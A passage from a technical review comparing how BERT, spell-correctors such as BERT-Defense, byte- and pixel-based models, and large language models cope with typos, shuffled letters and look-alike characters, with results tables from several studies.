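They then ran their search for the most damaging typos against a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives BERT's accuracy. For the correctors, it also gives the percentage of words they got wrong in a separate test with one edit in each eligible word. After the Deadline is an ordinary spell-checker that takes context into account.

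| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | – |
| After the Deadline | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Corrector with second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 6.9 |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 10.6 |

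Correction worked far better than adversarial training, which did not generalise to words the attacker had not damaged in the training data. But the most accurate corrector did not give the best protection. An attacker who can try many edits has more chances to succeed when the corrector produces more distinct outputs, even if most of them are harmless. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton call the share of edits that lead to distinct outputs the corrector's sensitivity. For models like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3 per cent when the corrector left unknown words unchanged and 11.3 per cent when it replaced them all with "a".

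Replacing unknown words can introduce errors, because some of those words are correct. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89 to 84 per cent, partly by overwriting the names of people and companies.

### The same corrector on Zéroe

Keller and colleagues tested this corrector on Zéroe beside the spell-checker Pyspellchecker and their own BERT-Defense. They took 400 short sentences and altered each in 19 ways, which gave 7,600 test sentences. The scenarios were:

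- each of the ten perturbations at p = 0.3
- phonetic respelling at four other levels
- two fixed pairs of perturbations, one applied after the other
- three settings with one or two randomly chosen perturbations

For look-alikes they used VIPER's description set, because BERT-Defense's optional rules compare pictures of characters and Zéroe's own look-alikes come from pictures too.

Each cell below gives the MoverScore (higher is better), followed by the average edit distance left after correction (lower is better). All perturbations use p = 0.3.

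| Perturbation | Pruthi's corrector | Pyspellchecker | BERT-Defense | BERT-Defense with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 0.45; 4.9 | 0.59; 3.1 | 0.85; 1.9 | 0.86; 1.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.42; 5.9 | 0.60; 2.8 | 0.83; 2.0 | 0.56; 2.4 |
| Joined words | 0.40; 6.2 | 0.46; 4.5 | 0.82; 2.0 | 0.81; 2.2 |
| Truncation | 0.39; 7.3 | 0.61; 3.3 | 0.78; 2.9 | 0.77; 3.1 |
| Natural errors | 0.42; 7.6 | 0.50; 4.9 | 0.76; 3.4 | 0.51; 3.3 |
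| Look-alikes | 0.26; 12.5 | 0.39; 8.5 | 0.70; 5.0 | 0.83; 2.3 |
| Disemvowelling | 0.38; 9.5 | 0.34; 9.5 | 0.57; 9.3 | 0.79; 3.0 |
| Phonetic | 0.30; 11.3 | 0.40; 8.3 | 0.57; 8.8 | 0.59; 7.6 |
| Inner shuffle | 0.52; 7.0 | 0.44; 9.3 | 0.54; 9.9 | 0.84; 2.8 |
| Full shuffle | 0.28; 16.1 | 0.31; 14.4 | 0.40; 14.8 | 0.69; 3.2 |

The corrector that had protected BERT so well against typos had a lower MoverScore than the plain spell-checker in 17 of the 19 scenarios, all except inner shuffling and disemvowelling. It was weakest on look-alikes and full shuffling, which are unlike anything in its training data.

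The corrector also lost to the spell-checker on keyboard typos, which it had trained on, so unfamiliar perturbations can't be the whole explanation. Zéroe's typos are harsher than those of Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, who changed one inner letter per word and left short words alone. Zéroe can change the first or last letter, which the corrector relies on most, and can alter short words, such as turning "is" into "ix".

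The corrector's vocabulary may be another problem. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) explain in *adversarial misspellings*, the documentation for their code, that the ready-made corrector was trained on film reviews. If Keller and colleagues used that version, it was correcting unfamiliar material. It turned "A man ix riding ;n s voat" into "a man imax riding on s voat", which fits this suspicion because IMAX is a cinema format.

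The result for inner shuffling supports this. The corrector receives the same input for a shuffled word as for the correctly spelled one, so letter order can't have caused its mistakes. Its MoverScore of only 0.52 must come from words outside its vocabulary or errors it would also make on clean text. The poor results on Zéroe therefore reflect both new kinds of damage and a new kind of text. Retraining the corrector on sentences like those in Zéroe would separate the two causes.

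### How BERT-Defense combines spelling and context

BERT-Defense does not train on perturbed text. It starts with the possible ways to divide each string into words, then works through three stages.

The first stage uses only spelling. It turns the edit distances between the damaged word and the entries in BERT's dictionary into probabilities. An entry at distance d gets a weight proportional to e^(−d), so each additional edit makes it about 2.7 times less likely.

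In the second stage, BERT looks at context. The program hides one position in the sentence and asks BERT which words would fit there. The neighbouring words may be damaged too, so BERT doesn't receive one guess for each of them. It receives an average of the candidates' vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. The program then multiplies the two sources of evidence:

P(word | spelling, context) ∝ P(word | spelling) × P(word | context)

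For "voat" in "A man ix riding ;n s voat", a simplified calculation with invented context probabilities would be:

| Candidate | Edits | Spelling weight | Context probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| car | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| coat | 1 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

"Car" fits the sentence best and "coat" is as close in spelling as "boat", but only "boat" does well on both. The program uses the product of the two scores as the new probability for that position, then moves on to another. It makes twice as many updates as there are tokens, so improvements to one word can help with the next.

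The final stage chooses among sentences, one for each way of dividing the text. Each sentence consists of the most probable word at every position. The program multiplies GPT's rating of each sentence by the probability that the first stage assigned to its division, and keeps the sentence with the highest product.

The corrector changed the sentence containing "voat" to "a man is riding in a boat". The original had "on a boat", but no corrector could have determined that from ";n".

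### Where it succeeds and fails

BERT-Defense had the highest MoverScore of the three methods in every scenario, though it only slightly beat Pruthi's corrector on inner shuffling (0.54 against 0.52). The differences were statistically significant in all three random settings.

BERT-Defense's lead is much less clear in edit distance. With two random perturbations in a row, each at p = 0.6, it scored 0.26 against Pyspellchecker's 0.12, but left 22.3 edits per sentence against 20.5. Keller and colleagues explain that BERT-Defense searches for a sentence that makes sense as a whole, so when it fails, it tends to produce fluent text that has little to do with the original. It turned the heavily damaged sentence about China giving regulators access to audit records into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over".

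Even a mild perturbation can lead to a plausible but false correction. With truncated words, "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" became "a large dog running in some grass", changing two dogs to one. Pruthi's corrector left "larg" and "runnin" as they were. That looks worse, but a reader or a later program can detect the errors.

Keller and colleagues removed the parts one at a time in the setting with two random perturbations at p = 0.3. Removing edit distance lowered the score most, because BERT often had too little intact context to predict from. Removing BERT also lowered the score considerably. Removing GPT made no real difference, so the last stage could probably use edit distance alone.

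All three methods introduced mistakes into clean sentences. BERT-Defense made a few more than Pyspellchecker and fewer than Pruthi's corrector. It was also slower, taking 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, compared with 1.3 for Pyspellchecker and 0.1 for Pruthi's corrector. BERT-Defense would take about 93 days to process a million one-sentence comments at that rate.

### Rules for known perturbations

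The last column of the results table is for a version that knows which perturbations Zéroe contains, though not which one a given sentence has been through. It changes the cost of certain edits:

- Replacing a character with a similar-looking one costs less than a full edit.
- Deleting a repeated symbol becomes cheaper the more often it occurs. Three identical symbols in a word cost about 1.7 edits to remove, not 3.
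- Adding a vowel to a word that has none costs 0.3. "Hrmlss" is then 0.6 from "harmless" instead of 2.
- An exact anagram costs 1, however many letters have moved. The shuffled "hmarsels" drops from 4 to 1.

The rules reduced the remaining edits from 14.8 to 3.2 on fully shuffled text and from 9.3 to 3.0 on text with its vowels removed. They slightly increased the remaining edits on truncated words, joined words and keyboard typos, which had no rule.

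Some of the MoverScores for this version are suspect because they differ widely even where the number of remaining edits is almost the same. The score is 0.56 on keyboard typos, with 2.4 edits remaining, but 0.83 on look-alikes, with 2.3 remaining. There is a similar mismatch on natural errors, so edit distance is the safer guide to what the rules did.

A developer who knows the likely perturbations can therefore gain a lot from a few hand-written rules, much as RoBERTa improved most when it was trained on the same perturbation it was tested on. But people invent new ways to disguise words, and a rule for anagrams doesn't help with a phonetic respelling like "dreyvinn".

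### Correction or built-in robustness

Correction has practical advantages. One corrector can serve many models, and training it requires only ordinary text, not task labels. Keller and colleagues add that people can inspect the restored sentence. Eger and Benz accept that a correction layer would probably fix many of RoBERTa's errors, but they think models should eventually handle damaged text without one, as people do.

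A further, practical reason to build robustness into the model is that a corrector has to choose one reading before the model sees the text. The model can't recover any reading the corrector discarded. Even BERT-Defense, which keeps several candidates while it works, passes on a single sentence.

The Zéroe experiments don't show whether adversarial training or correcting the text first works better. Eger and Benz measured accuracy on three tasks after adversarial training, while Keller and colleagues measured how well the correctors restored sentences. Neither group ran RoBERTa on the corrected text. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) comes closer to a suitable design, with separate tests for classifying disguised text and for restoring it. *SubTokenTest* (2026) also tests restoration separately, using prompts in which look-alike symbols replace letters.

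Recent correctors often use a large language model. In *Robustness of Prompting* (2025), a program uses pairs of original and damaged questions to generate an instruction for correcting damaged ones. A model such as GPT-4o then follows that instruction to repair each new question before answering it.

However, a stronger model does not guarantee a useful correction. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested several remedies on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They changed or swapped one letter in 10 per cent of the words, which is much milder than most of the changes in Zéroe. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table converts their results into percentage points of accuracy.

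| | BoolQ, keyboard typos | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, keyboard typos | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to the typos | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Change with a spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Change when warned about typos | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Change when the model corrects the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

Each test had only 100 questions, so the spell-checker's effects, between one and four answers, could easily be chance. The collapse on BoolQ is far too large to be chance. When the model corrected the text itself, it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model rewrite the text. This fully repaired the damage from keyboard typos on BoolQ but had no effect in the other three conditions.

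Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that flags suspicious words before trying to repair them. It detected damaged words fairly well, but restored the right word only 67 to 70 per cent of the time and wrongly changed 22 to 25 per cent of words in its repairs. Accuracy did not improve significantly in any of eight tests. They think a fluent wrong word does more harm than a visible misspelling, which at least shows that something is wrong. BERT-Defense carries the same risk when it fails.

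The researchers conclude from this that robustness has to be part of how a model represents text, because a corrector can't recover information that a typo has destroyed. Their main example is numbers. On mathematics problems that models had solved without typos, swaps within a number led to a wrong answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for other swaps.

But this example also counts against built-in robustness. If a swap turns "14" into "41", the problem has changed, and a careful person would also get the original answer wrong. Such cases don't belong in a test of text that people can still read. The 33 per cent figure is better evidence of a weakness in the models, because most of those swaps damaged words that readers could have worked out. Zhu and colleagues suggest several remedies, including character- or byte-based input, more flexible tokenisation and changes to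 training, but did not test any of them.

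## Models that read characters, bytes or images of text

If a model fails because its tokeniser breaks altered words into unfamiliar pieces, it might do better without a tokeniser. Researchers have built models that take single characters or bytes as input, learn to group bytes, or process an image of the text. Following one altered word through each kind of model shows how they differ. The example here is "attack" with its second "a" replaced by the identical-looking Cyrillic "а".

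### Characters and bytes

A character model looks up a learned vector for each character, and its layers combine the vectors of neighbouring characters. A byte model does the same with bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text.

| Input | "attack" | With a Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 97, 116, 116, 97, 99, 107 | 97, 116, 116, **1072**, 99, 107 |
| Bytes | 97, 116, 116, 97, 99, 107 | 97, 116, 116, **208, 176**, 99, 107 |

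Five of the six letters reach the model unchanged, whereas a subword tokeniser would replace the familiar token with several unrelated ones. Most of Zéroe's changes to letters also leave much of the model's input intact. For example, "attcak" has the same six letters as "attack", and "ttck" has four of them.

A model that reads individual letters still has to learn how to use them. Belinkov and Bisk's character-based translation systems did badly on shuffled words because they were trained on correctly spelled text, which didn't teach them that "attcak" means the same thing as "attack".

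The Cyrillic letter is a harder problem, because its character number, 1072, and its bytes, 208 and 176, have no connection to 97, the number for the Latin letter. A character model may not even have a trained vector for 1072. A byte model has a vector for all 256 possible bytes, but it was trained on these two mainly in Russian and other Cyrillic text. This is consistent with Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, in which the byte model ByT5 lost about as much accuracy on styled letters as models with ordinary tokenisers.

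Accents are a partial exception. In slides on models that read images of text, Elizabeth Salesky gives the example of "Café" stored with a separate accent. Readers see four letters, but the computer stores five characters as six bytes: 67, 97, 102, 101, 204 and 129. The first four bytes spell "Cafe" and the last two are the accent, so a byte model still receives the whole unaccented word. If the computer instead stores "é" as a single character, the bytes 195 and 169 replace the 101 that stood for "e". The same accent can therefore be a mild or severe perturbation for a byte model, depending on how the software stored it.

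Byte input also makes sequences longer. A passage of 100 tokens might take 400 bytes, so a model that compares every position with every other would make 16 times as many comparisons.

### Groups of bytes

Newer designs reduce this cost by grouping the bytes before the largest part of the model processes them. The Byte Latent Transformer, a design from 2024, works roughly as follows:

1. A small network goes through the bytes in order and estimates how predictable the next one is.
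2. A new group starts wherever the next byte is hard to predict.
3. A second network turns each group into one vector, using the individual bytes in it.
4. The main model processes these vectors.
5. A last network turns the output back into bytes.

The end of "attack" is easy to predict from its beginning, so the whole word may form one group. If the second "a" is Cyrillic, nothing before it signals the change, so its first byte may join the group that starts with "att". The bytes after that are much harder to predict, and the word might end up as three groups: (97, 116, 116, 208), (176) and (99, 107).

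The altered word still breaks into smaller pieces, but this does less harm than with a fixed vocabulary. The vector for each group depends on the bytes in it, so the model receives some information about the unchanged letters. Unusual spellings are also split into more groups, so the main model does more computation on them. H-Net, from 2025, learns where to place the boundaries as part of its overall training instead of relying on a separate network's predictions. Neither method adds any information about what a character looks like.

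The noise tests for ByT5, the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net included random capitals, repeated letters and dropped letters. These tests overlap only slightly with Zéroe. Dropping random letters resembles disemvowelling, but the result is usually harder to read because readers rely on consonants more than vowels. Random capitals change "attack" to "aTtAcK", which can split the word into unfamiliar tokens, but a byte model has seen both "a" and "A" in many English words. Good results on these tests are evidence that a model handles unusual capitals and repeated or missing letters, but only weak evidence that it handles look-alike characters or phonetic respellings.

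### Text as a picture

Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, took a more radical approach. Their model, PIXEL, has no vocabulary of words, characters or bytes. It processes text as an image, in these steps:

1. A program draws the text as one long strip, 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide.
2. It cuts the strip into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches, which gives at most 529 of them.
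3. The model turns the pixels in each patch into a vector and adds information about the patch's position.
4. Twelve layers process the vectors together, much as BERT's layers process tokens.

If the font draws Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" identically, the altered "attack" produces exactly the same pixels as the original, so the model receives the same input. Using "ä" instead would change only a few pixels.

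PIXEL, like BERT, learned by filling gaps. The training program hid a quarter of the patches, in runs of one to six, and PIXEL had to redraw them from the rest. Training reduced the difference between its pixels and the real ones. The hidden runs often covered whole words or phrases, which the model couldn't restore just by completing the outline of a half-visible letter.

Rust and colleagues trained PIXEL on about 3.1 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They chose BERT for comparison because it had been trained on nearly the same material. For a task such as tagging, they replaced the part of PIXEL that redraws patches with a classifier and trained the resulting model on labelled examples.

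### PIXEL on Zéroe's perturbations

Rust and colleagues tested both models on part-of-speech tagging and on SNLI, the task of judging how two sentences relate. They used Zéroe's ten types of perturbation, with two changes that affect how to read the results.

The first change was to take look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters instead of using Zéroe's image-based neighbours. The list better suits PIXEL, which reads text as images, because Zéroe's method might replace "h" with "b", which would mislead PIXEL as easily as a person.

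The second change, which is more important, is that they perturbed the labelled training texts as well as the test texts, whereas Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on clean text in their main experiment. The results are therefore comparable to those from adversarial training on the same perturbation used in the test, which Eger and Benz called an unrealistic upper bound.

| Task and text | BERT | PIXEL |
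|---|---|---|
| Tagging, clean | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Tagging, look-alikes | down to 38% | above 92% |
| Tagging, other perturbations | little effect | little effect |
| SNLI, perturbed | larger losses at high levels | smaller losses at high levels |

When look-alike characters replaced letters, PIXEL kept at least 95 per cent of its tagging score on clean text (92 / 96.7), while BERT kept 39 per cent. PIXEL had no such advantage on the other perturbations in the tagging task, because training had already made both models fairly robust to them.

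Both models lost accuracy on SNLI, but PIXEL lost less under most of the perturbations. Rust and colleagues published the results for each perturbation and level only as charts, and each point comes from a single training run. They report that PIXEL sometimes failed to learn this type of task because of its random starting point, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

Two of their printed examples suggest that the test texts differed from Zéroe's description. The example of joined words, "Penguinsaredesignedtobestreamlined", has lost every space, although Zéroe's rule was meant to prevent such giant words. The example of natural errors includes "design4d" and "ti bd", which look like typing slips rather than the recorded mistakes of Wikipedia's editors. The results for these two perturbations may therefore be weaker evidence about real joined words and real misspellings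 than their labels suggest.

### What the look-alike result shows

BERT's fall to 38 per cent is partly due to a weakness specific to its tokeniser. If a word contains a character missing from BERT's vocabulary, the tokeniser replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. The model then receives none of the word's letters, not even the unaltered ones, and further training can't recover them.

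The same thing happened when Rust and colleagues tested tagging in other writing systems. In Coptic, 93.6 per cent of BERT's tokens were unknown, and its accuracy was 26.5 per cent, compared with 96.0 per cent for PIXEL. Across nine languages, the share of unknown tokens correlated strongly with PIXEL's lead (0.9). RoBERTa, which has no unknown tokens, might well have done much better than BERT after the same training on look-alikes, which would have reduced PIXEL's lead.

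It is also unclear how much of PIXEL's own score comes from recognising similar shapes. Rust and colleagues trained and tested it on clean text in different fonts, including one that draws each letter as an object or animal:

| Font | Tagging | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Usual font | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| Similar font with serifs | 95.9% | 84.2% |
| Objects and animals | 93.9% | 72.9% |

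PIXEL still tagged 93.9 per cent of words correctly when the pictures bore no resemblance to the letters, because it had learned the new alphabet from the labelled examples. The look-alike test is harder in one way, since a letter can have several substitutes, but a score above 92 per cent after training on look-alikes doesn't prove that PIXEL detected the resemblance. Training on clean text and testing on look-alikes would test this more directly. Rust and colleagues say that the robustness may depend on this training, and that PIXEL can perform poorly when text looks different from the text it was trained on.

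The middle row shows a weakness of reading text as images. Switching to an ordinary serif font lowered PIXEL's accuracy on sentiment by more than 5 points, even though the model had trained on labelled examples in that font. Few people would have trouble with this change, and it would not affect a model that reads characters.

### Lower scores on clean English

PIXEL also starts from a lower level on most English tasks. The scores below use different scales, but higher is always better.

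| Task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Average on GLUE | 80.0 | 74.1 |

MNLI and SNLI involve the same kind of task. If BERT's lead over PIXEL on clean text is similar on both, a perturbation has to lower BERT's accuracy by about 6 points more than PIXEL's before PIXEL becomes more accurate on SNLI. BERT could be the better choice for texts with only occasional typos, despite being less robust.

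Some of the gap may come from the amount of training, since Rust and colleagues suggest that PIXEL needs more than BERT to learn the same things. They lacked the computing power to train a larger version. The question-answering score has a separate problem. PIXEL marks its answers in whole patches, and a patch can contain the end of one word and the start of the next, so a correct answer may include stray letters. In *Pixology*, Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues also describe PIXEL as falling short of models like BERT in most areas apart from robustness and transfer to other writing systems.

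### A controlled test with spoken keywords

PIXEL and BERT differ in more than their input, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of using images. In *PIXEL-KWS*, Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on keyword spotting, where a system decides whether a recording contains a keyword the user has typed.

The systems Char-KWS and PIXEL-KWS differ only in how they take in typed characters. Char-KWS looks up a learned vector for each character. PIXEL-KWS draws each character as a 16 by 16 pixel greyscale image, which a small network turns into a vector. Both systems then combine the character vectors into a single vector for the keyword and compare it with a vector for the recording.

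The researchers then altered the keywords, but not the recordings, using ten homoglyph substitutions and eight leet digits. The table gives the equal error rate, which is measured at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50 per cent. In the hard test, the wrong keywords resemble the right ones.

| Keywords | Easy, characters | Easy, images | Hard, characters | Hard, images |
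|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.43% | 0.41% | 9.55% | 9.57% |
| All possible homoglyphs | 25.68% | 2.65% | 40.85% | 20.81% |
| All possible leet digits | 13.13% | 9.31% | 36.01% | 31.65% |

The two systems perform almost equally well on clean keywords, so image input doesn't have to bring the lower clean scores seen with PIXEL. When the keywords contained homoglyphs, using images prevented most of the performance loss in the easy test and nearly two-thirds of it in the hard one.

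The images helped much less with leet. Leet substitutions affected only 42 per cent of the characters, compared with 67 per cent for homoglyphs, yet they harmed the image-based system more. A "3" looks only somewhat like an "e", and the difference evidently affected this network more than it did the readers in Perea and colleagues' experiment.

Char-KWS also had an unusual disadvantage because its training text contained none of the substitutes, so it had no learned vector for a Cyrillic "а" or even a "3". A language model trained on internet text would have seen both many times, so it might lose less. PIXEL-KWS had not seen the substitutes either, but Arigala and colleagues found that its vectors for a letter and its homoglyph had an average similarity of 0.785. Identical vectors score 1, and two different Latin letters score about zero. The PIXEL experiments provide no such direct evidence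 of visual similarity.

### Images in, words out

PIXEL can classify text but can't write it, because it was trained to produce pixels. PIXAR, a later model, generates pictures of words, which separate software must then turn back into text. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by using images only for the input. Its model receives each token as a small picture and predicts the next token from an ordinary vocabulary.

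The researchers trained the model alongside an otherwise identical model that took normal tokens as input, then replaced a growing share of the characters in English passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Characters replaced | Token input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 269 | 139 |
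| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
| 20% | 46,543 | 242 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

The contrast is very large, but the test favoured the image model. Yang and colleagues assumed that an altered sentence would split into tokens at the same places as the clean one, though in practice it usually wouldn't. The image model was therefore given the original token boundaries, while its counterpart was not.

The two models may have been predicting different things. The image model's vocabulary has no entry for a picture of a damaged token, so the model was presumably scored on the original token. The twin apparently had to predict the random substitutes, which no model could do well. The twin's perplexity of 79,457 is worse than the 32,001 it would get by treating every token in its vocabulary as equally likely.

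In Yang and colleagues' test on film reviews, both models had to choose between positive and negative. They report that accuracy fell by 0.3 with image input and 0.6 with token input. If these are fractions of 1, the token model ended with an accuracy of 0.4 at most, which is worse than guessing. Something other than lost information must have contributed to that result.

Large models that have already been trained can also take images of text as input. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Lotz and others for tasks such as translation, which keeps the instructions as ordinary text and gives the model only the words to translate as images. A developer could in principle do the same with suspicious words and leave the rest of the text to the tokeniser.

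### What survives in each form

The choice of input determines what information about an altered word reaches the model. Whether the model uses it depends on training.

| Perturbation | Characters or bytes | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled letters | all letters, in a new order | all shapes, in new places |
| Missing vowels | the consonants | the consonants, closer together |
| Inserted symbols | all letters, further apart | all letters, further apart |
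| Joined words | everything except the space | everything except the gap |
| Look-alikes | only the unaltered letters | similar or identical shapes |
| Respelling by sound | only the letters that stay the same | only the letters that stay the same |

Images have a clear advantage in only one row. They can even be at a disadvantage when letters are missing, because the text to the right shifts left and the patches cut through its letters in different places. Rust and colleagues limited this problem in tagging by starting each word on a new patch, but that requires knowing where each word begins, and text without spaces doesn't mark this.

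Neither bytes nor images represent how a word sounds. "Fone" and "phone" share their last three letters, so a byte model and an image model both receive evidence that the words are related. But neither the byte value of "f" (102) nor its shape indicates that it sounds like "ph". However the bytes are grouped, a model can learn this only from its training data, for example from text that uses both spellings in the same contexts.

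PIXEL-KWS is trained to match typed keywords with audio recordings, so it does have to learn how letters are pronounced. Testing it on a keyword typed as "fone" would show whether it can use that knowledge on unfamiliar spellings, but Arigala and colleagues tested only homoglyphs and leet.

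## Large language models, in English and other languages

RoBERTa needed training on labelled examples before it could do a task. The much larger models behind today's chatbots follow written instructions, so researchers can ask them to restore a damaged sentence or answer a question about it. These requests test different abilities. A model may answer correctly without working out every word, and a model that restores text well when asked may still make mistakes when it has to use damaged text for something else.

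### GPT-4 on shuffled letters

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested both abilities on GPT-4 and more than a dozen other models. They took sentences from weekly news quiz questions dated 17 March to 4 August 2023. Their version of GPT-4 dates from 14 March, so it is unlikely to have memorised the stories. They shuffled either all the letters of each word, all but the first, or all but the first and last, and left numbers unchanged. One fully shuffled sentence began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters".

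In the first task, the models had to write out the original version of 418 sentences. The recovery rate is the share of the damage that a model repaired:

recovery rate = (edits before restoration − edits after) / edits before

On average, a fully shuffled sentence was about 134.7 edits from the original and GPT-4's version was 5.5 edits away, so GPT-4's recovery rate was (134.7 − 5.5) / 134.7, or 95.9 per cent.

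In the second task, the models answered 346 multiple-choice questions about the sentences. The shuffling affected only the sentences, not the questions or answer options. Cao and colleagues also replaced the letters in the sentences with random ones to find out how much a model could answer without the sentence. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Recovery, inner shuffle | Recovery, full shuffle | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, full shuffle | Accuracy, random letters |
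|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8 | 77.9 | 97.1 | 81.8 | 52.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4 | 18.6 | 93.9 | 77.5 | 54.9 |
| Falcon-180b | 82.7 | below 0 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71.3 | below 0 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 57.2 |

A recovery rate below zero means that the model's answer was further from the original than the shuffled sentence had been.

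Even with random letters, GPT-4 answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly, far more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. It still had the question, the options and any numbers. A fair measure of how well it used the shuffled sentence therefore starts from that floor:

share kept = (93.35 − 62.14) / (97.69 − 62.14) = 0.88

GPT-4 kept 88 per cent of the benefit of having the sentence. The older text-davinci-003 kept 58 per cent, although it repaired less than a fifth of the damage when asked to restore fully shuffled text. Llama-2-70b kept 34 per cent and could not restore such text at all. Answering was easier than restoring the text, partly because the options contained correctly spelled names, so a model only had to match "oJn amRh" with "Jon Rahm".

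In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 restored fully shuffled words almost as well as words with their first and last letters in place. People find these two perturbations very different, and Keller and colleagues' participants struggled with full shuffling. GPT-4 may therefore have been better than people at this task, though Cao and colleagues tested no human readers. The less capable models were more like people in that the position of the fixed letters affected their performance, and the first letter helped more than the last.

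Access to single bytes did not help by itself. ByT5, which reads text as bytes, fell from 73.1 to 26.3 per cent on the questions, barely above the 25.1 per cent it scored with random letters.

### Word form and context

Few English words differ from another only in the order of their inner letters, so a shuffled word usually remains identifiable, as Sperduti and Moreo found. A model could identify it from its letters, from the surrounding words or from both. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources inside three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

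The researchers used 7,556 passages, each with a target word of at least ten letters that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. They varied the scramble ratio and context integrity, each in five steps from 0 to 1. The scramble ratio is the share of the target word's inner letters that they shuffled. At 0.5, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". Context integrity is the share of the other words that they left in place, with underscores replacing the rest.

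Their measure, SemRecScore (Semantic Reconstruction Score), compares the model's internal representation of the scrambled word with that of the original:

1. Give the model the correctly spelled word, and record the vector for its single token at each layer.
2. Give the model the scrambled word, which splits into several tokens, and record the vector for the last of them at each layer.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors, layer by layer, with the same formula that Eger and colleagues used to compare pictures of characters.

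A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers used the last token because a model that processes text from left to right doesn't have the whole word until that point. They also checked the score against the models' behaviour. When one version of a word was much more scrambled than another, the version with the lower score almost always changed the model's predictions more.

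The vectors for scrambled and original words were unrelated at the start but grew more similar from layer to layer. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, the similarity came close to 1 by the last layer, but with all of them shuffled it reached only about 0.5. Removing context made almost no difference, though similarity dropped slightly when none was left. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend mainly on a word's form, meaning its letters, whereas people turn to context when the letters are not enough.

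The experiment's design may have understated how useful context is. Llama models process text from left to right, so the vector at the scrambled word can't contain information from the words that follow. In the researchers' example, "with the dictator" comes after "relatinioshp", so removing it could not have affected the score. The model might still use those words later, when it has to answer a question. Context also matters less for long words, because few other words fit their letters. Words such as "form" and "from", which have the same letters, would be a harder test.

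The contrast with people is also uncertain. The study tested no human readers and took the comparison from earlier literature. Rayner and colleagues concluded from their reading experiments that people can't make up for missing letters from context alone.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then fell in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model may reinterpret such a word as something unrelated. The later layers also prepare the prediction of the next token, so the fall need not mean that the model understands the text less well.

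### Newer models on English text

No published study appears to have run a current model on Zéroe's full catalogue, but recent work covers parts of it. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) compares typing errors, shuffled letters and inserted characters, and notes that shuffling and insertion can break a text into single-character tokens. *LANTERN* (2026) removes letters, though not specifically vowels, from benchmark questions. This lowered every tested model's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The largest drop was 8.85 per cent, for the small Phi-3.5-mini, but the researchers found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness.

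The most capable model in these tests is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Zhu and colleagues tested it and the older GPT-4o with the same mild typos they had used on Llama. These change or swap one letter in 10 per cent of the words. Keyboard typos lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 8.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. GPT-5.4, in its standard mode, dropped 9.3 points from 90.8 per cent.

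This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for GPT-4, which lost only 4.3 points on the news questions when every word of the supporting sentence was shuffled. The tests differ in several ways that could explain it:

- Cao and colleagues left the questions, answer options and numbers intact, while Zhu and colleagues' typos could damage a number that the answer depended on.
- The news questions usually required finding a fact in one sentence. The other benchmarks include mathematics problems, where an early mistake spoils the result.
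- Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, while a keyboard typo replaces one of them.
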